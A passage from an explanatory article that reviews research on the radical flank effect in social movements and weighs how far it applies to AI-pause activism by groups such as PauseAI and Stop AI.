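Doug McAdam, a Stanford sociologist who studies social movements, told Duffy that movements often produce a radical wing, which can make the moderates more credible. Researchers call this the radical flank effect and have tested it on other causes.

*Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 participants, one about animal rights and one about climate change. Participants read about a moderate group and a second group in the same movement, and the researchers varied how radical the second group was. Participants supported the moderates more when the second group used radical tactics, such as destroying property, because the moderates seemed less extreme by comparison. Radical demands without radical tactics did not have this effect. This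 is weak evidence against the hope that calling for a total shutdown makes a milder treaty look reasonable, though the experiments measured public sympathy for a group rather than which policies politicians would consider.

*Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar finding from a real protest. It draws on surveys of about 1,400 British adults before and after the group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, London's orbital motorway, in 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate group. Overall support for Friends of the Earth rose by only two or three percentage points, and other climate news could have contributed.

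Armed violence has a worse record. *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?* (Chenoweth and Schock, 2015) compared 106 mainly nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of which aimed to remove a government or win independence. On average, armed groups fighting for the same cause did not help these campaigns. Fewer people took part in the peaceful campaign where such groups existed, and smaller campaigns were less likely to succeed.

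These findings carry over to AI only in part. Stop AI's blockades resemble Just Stop Oil's, but far fewer people noticed them because they blocked one company's door rather than a motorway. The benefit to moderates also depends on whether the public can tell the groups apart. Friends of the Earth was well known in Britain long before Just Stop Oil existed. PauseAI and Stop AI are both young and have similar names, and after the attack on Altman's home some commentators called the suspect a PauseAI activist. People who confuse the two groups are more likely to blame the moderates for the radicals' conduct than to credit them for avoiding it.
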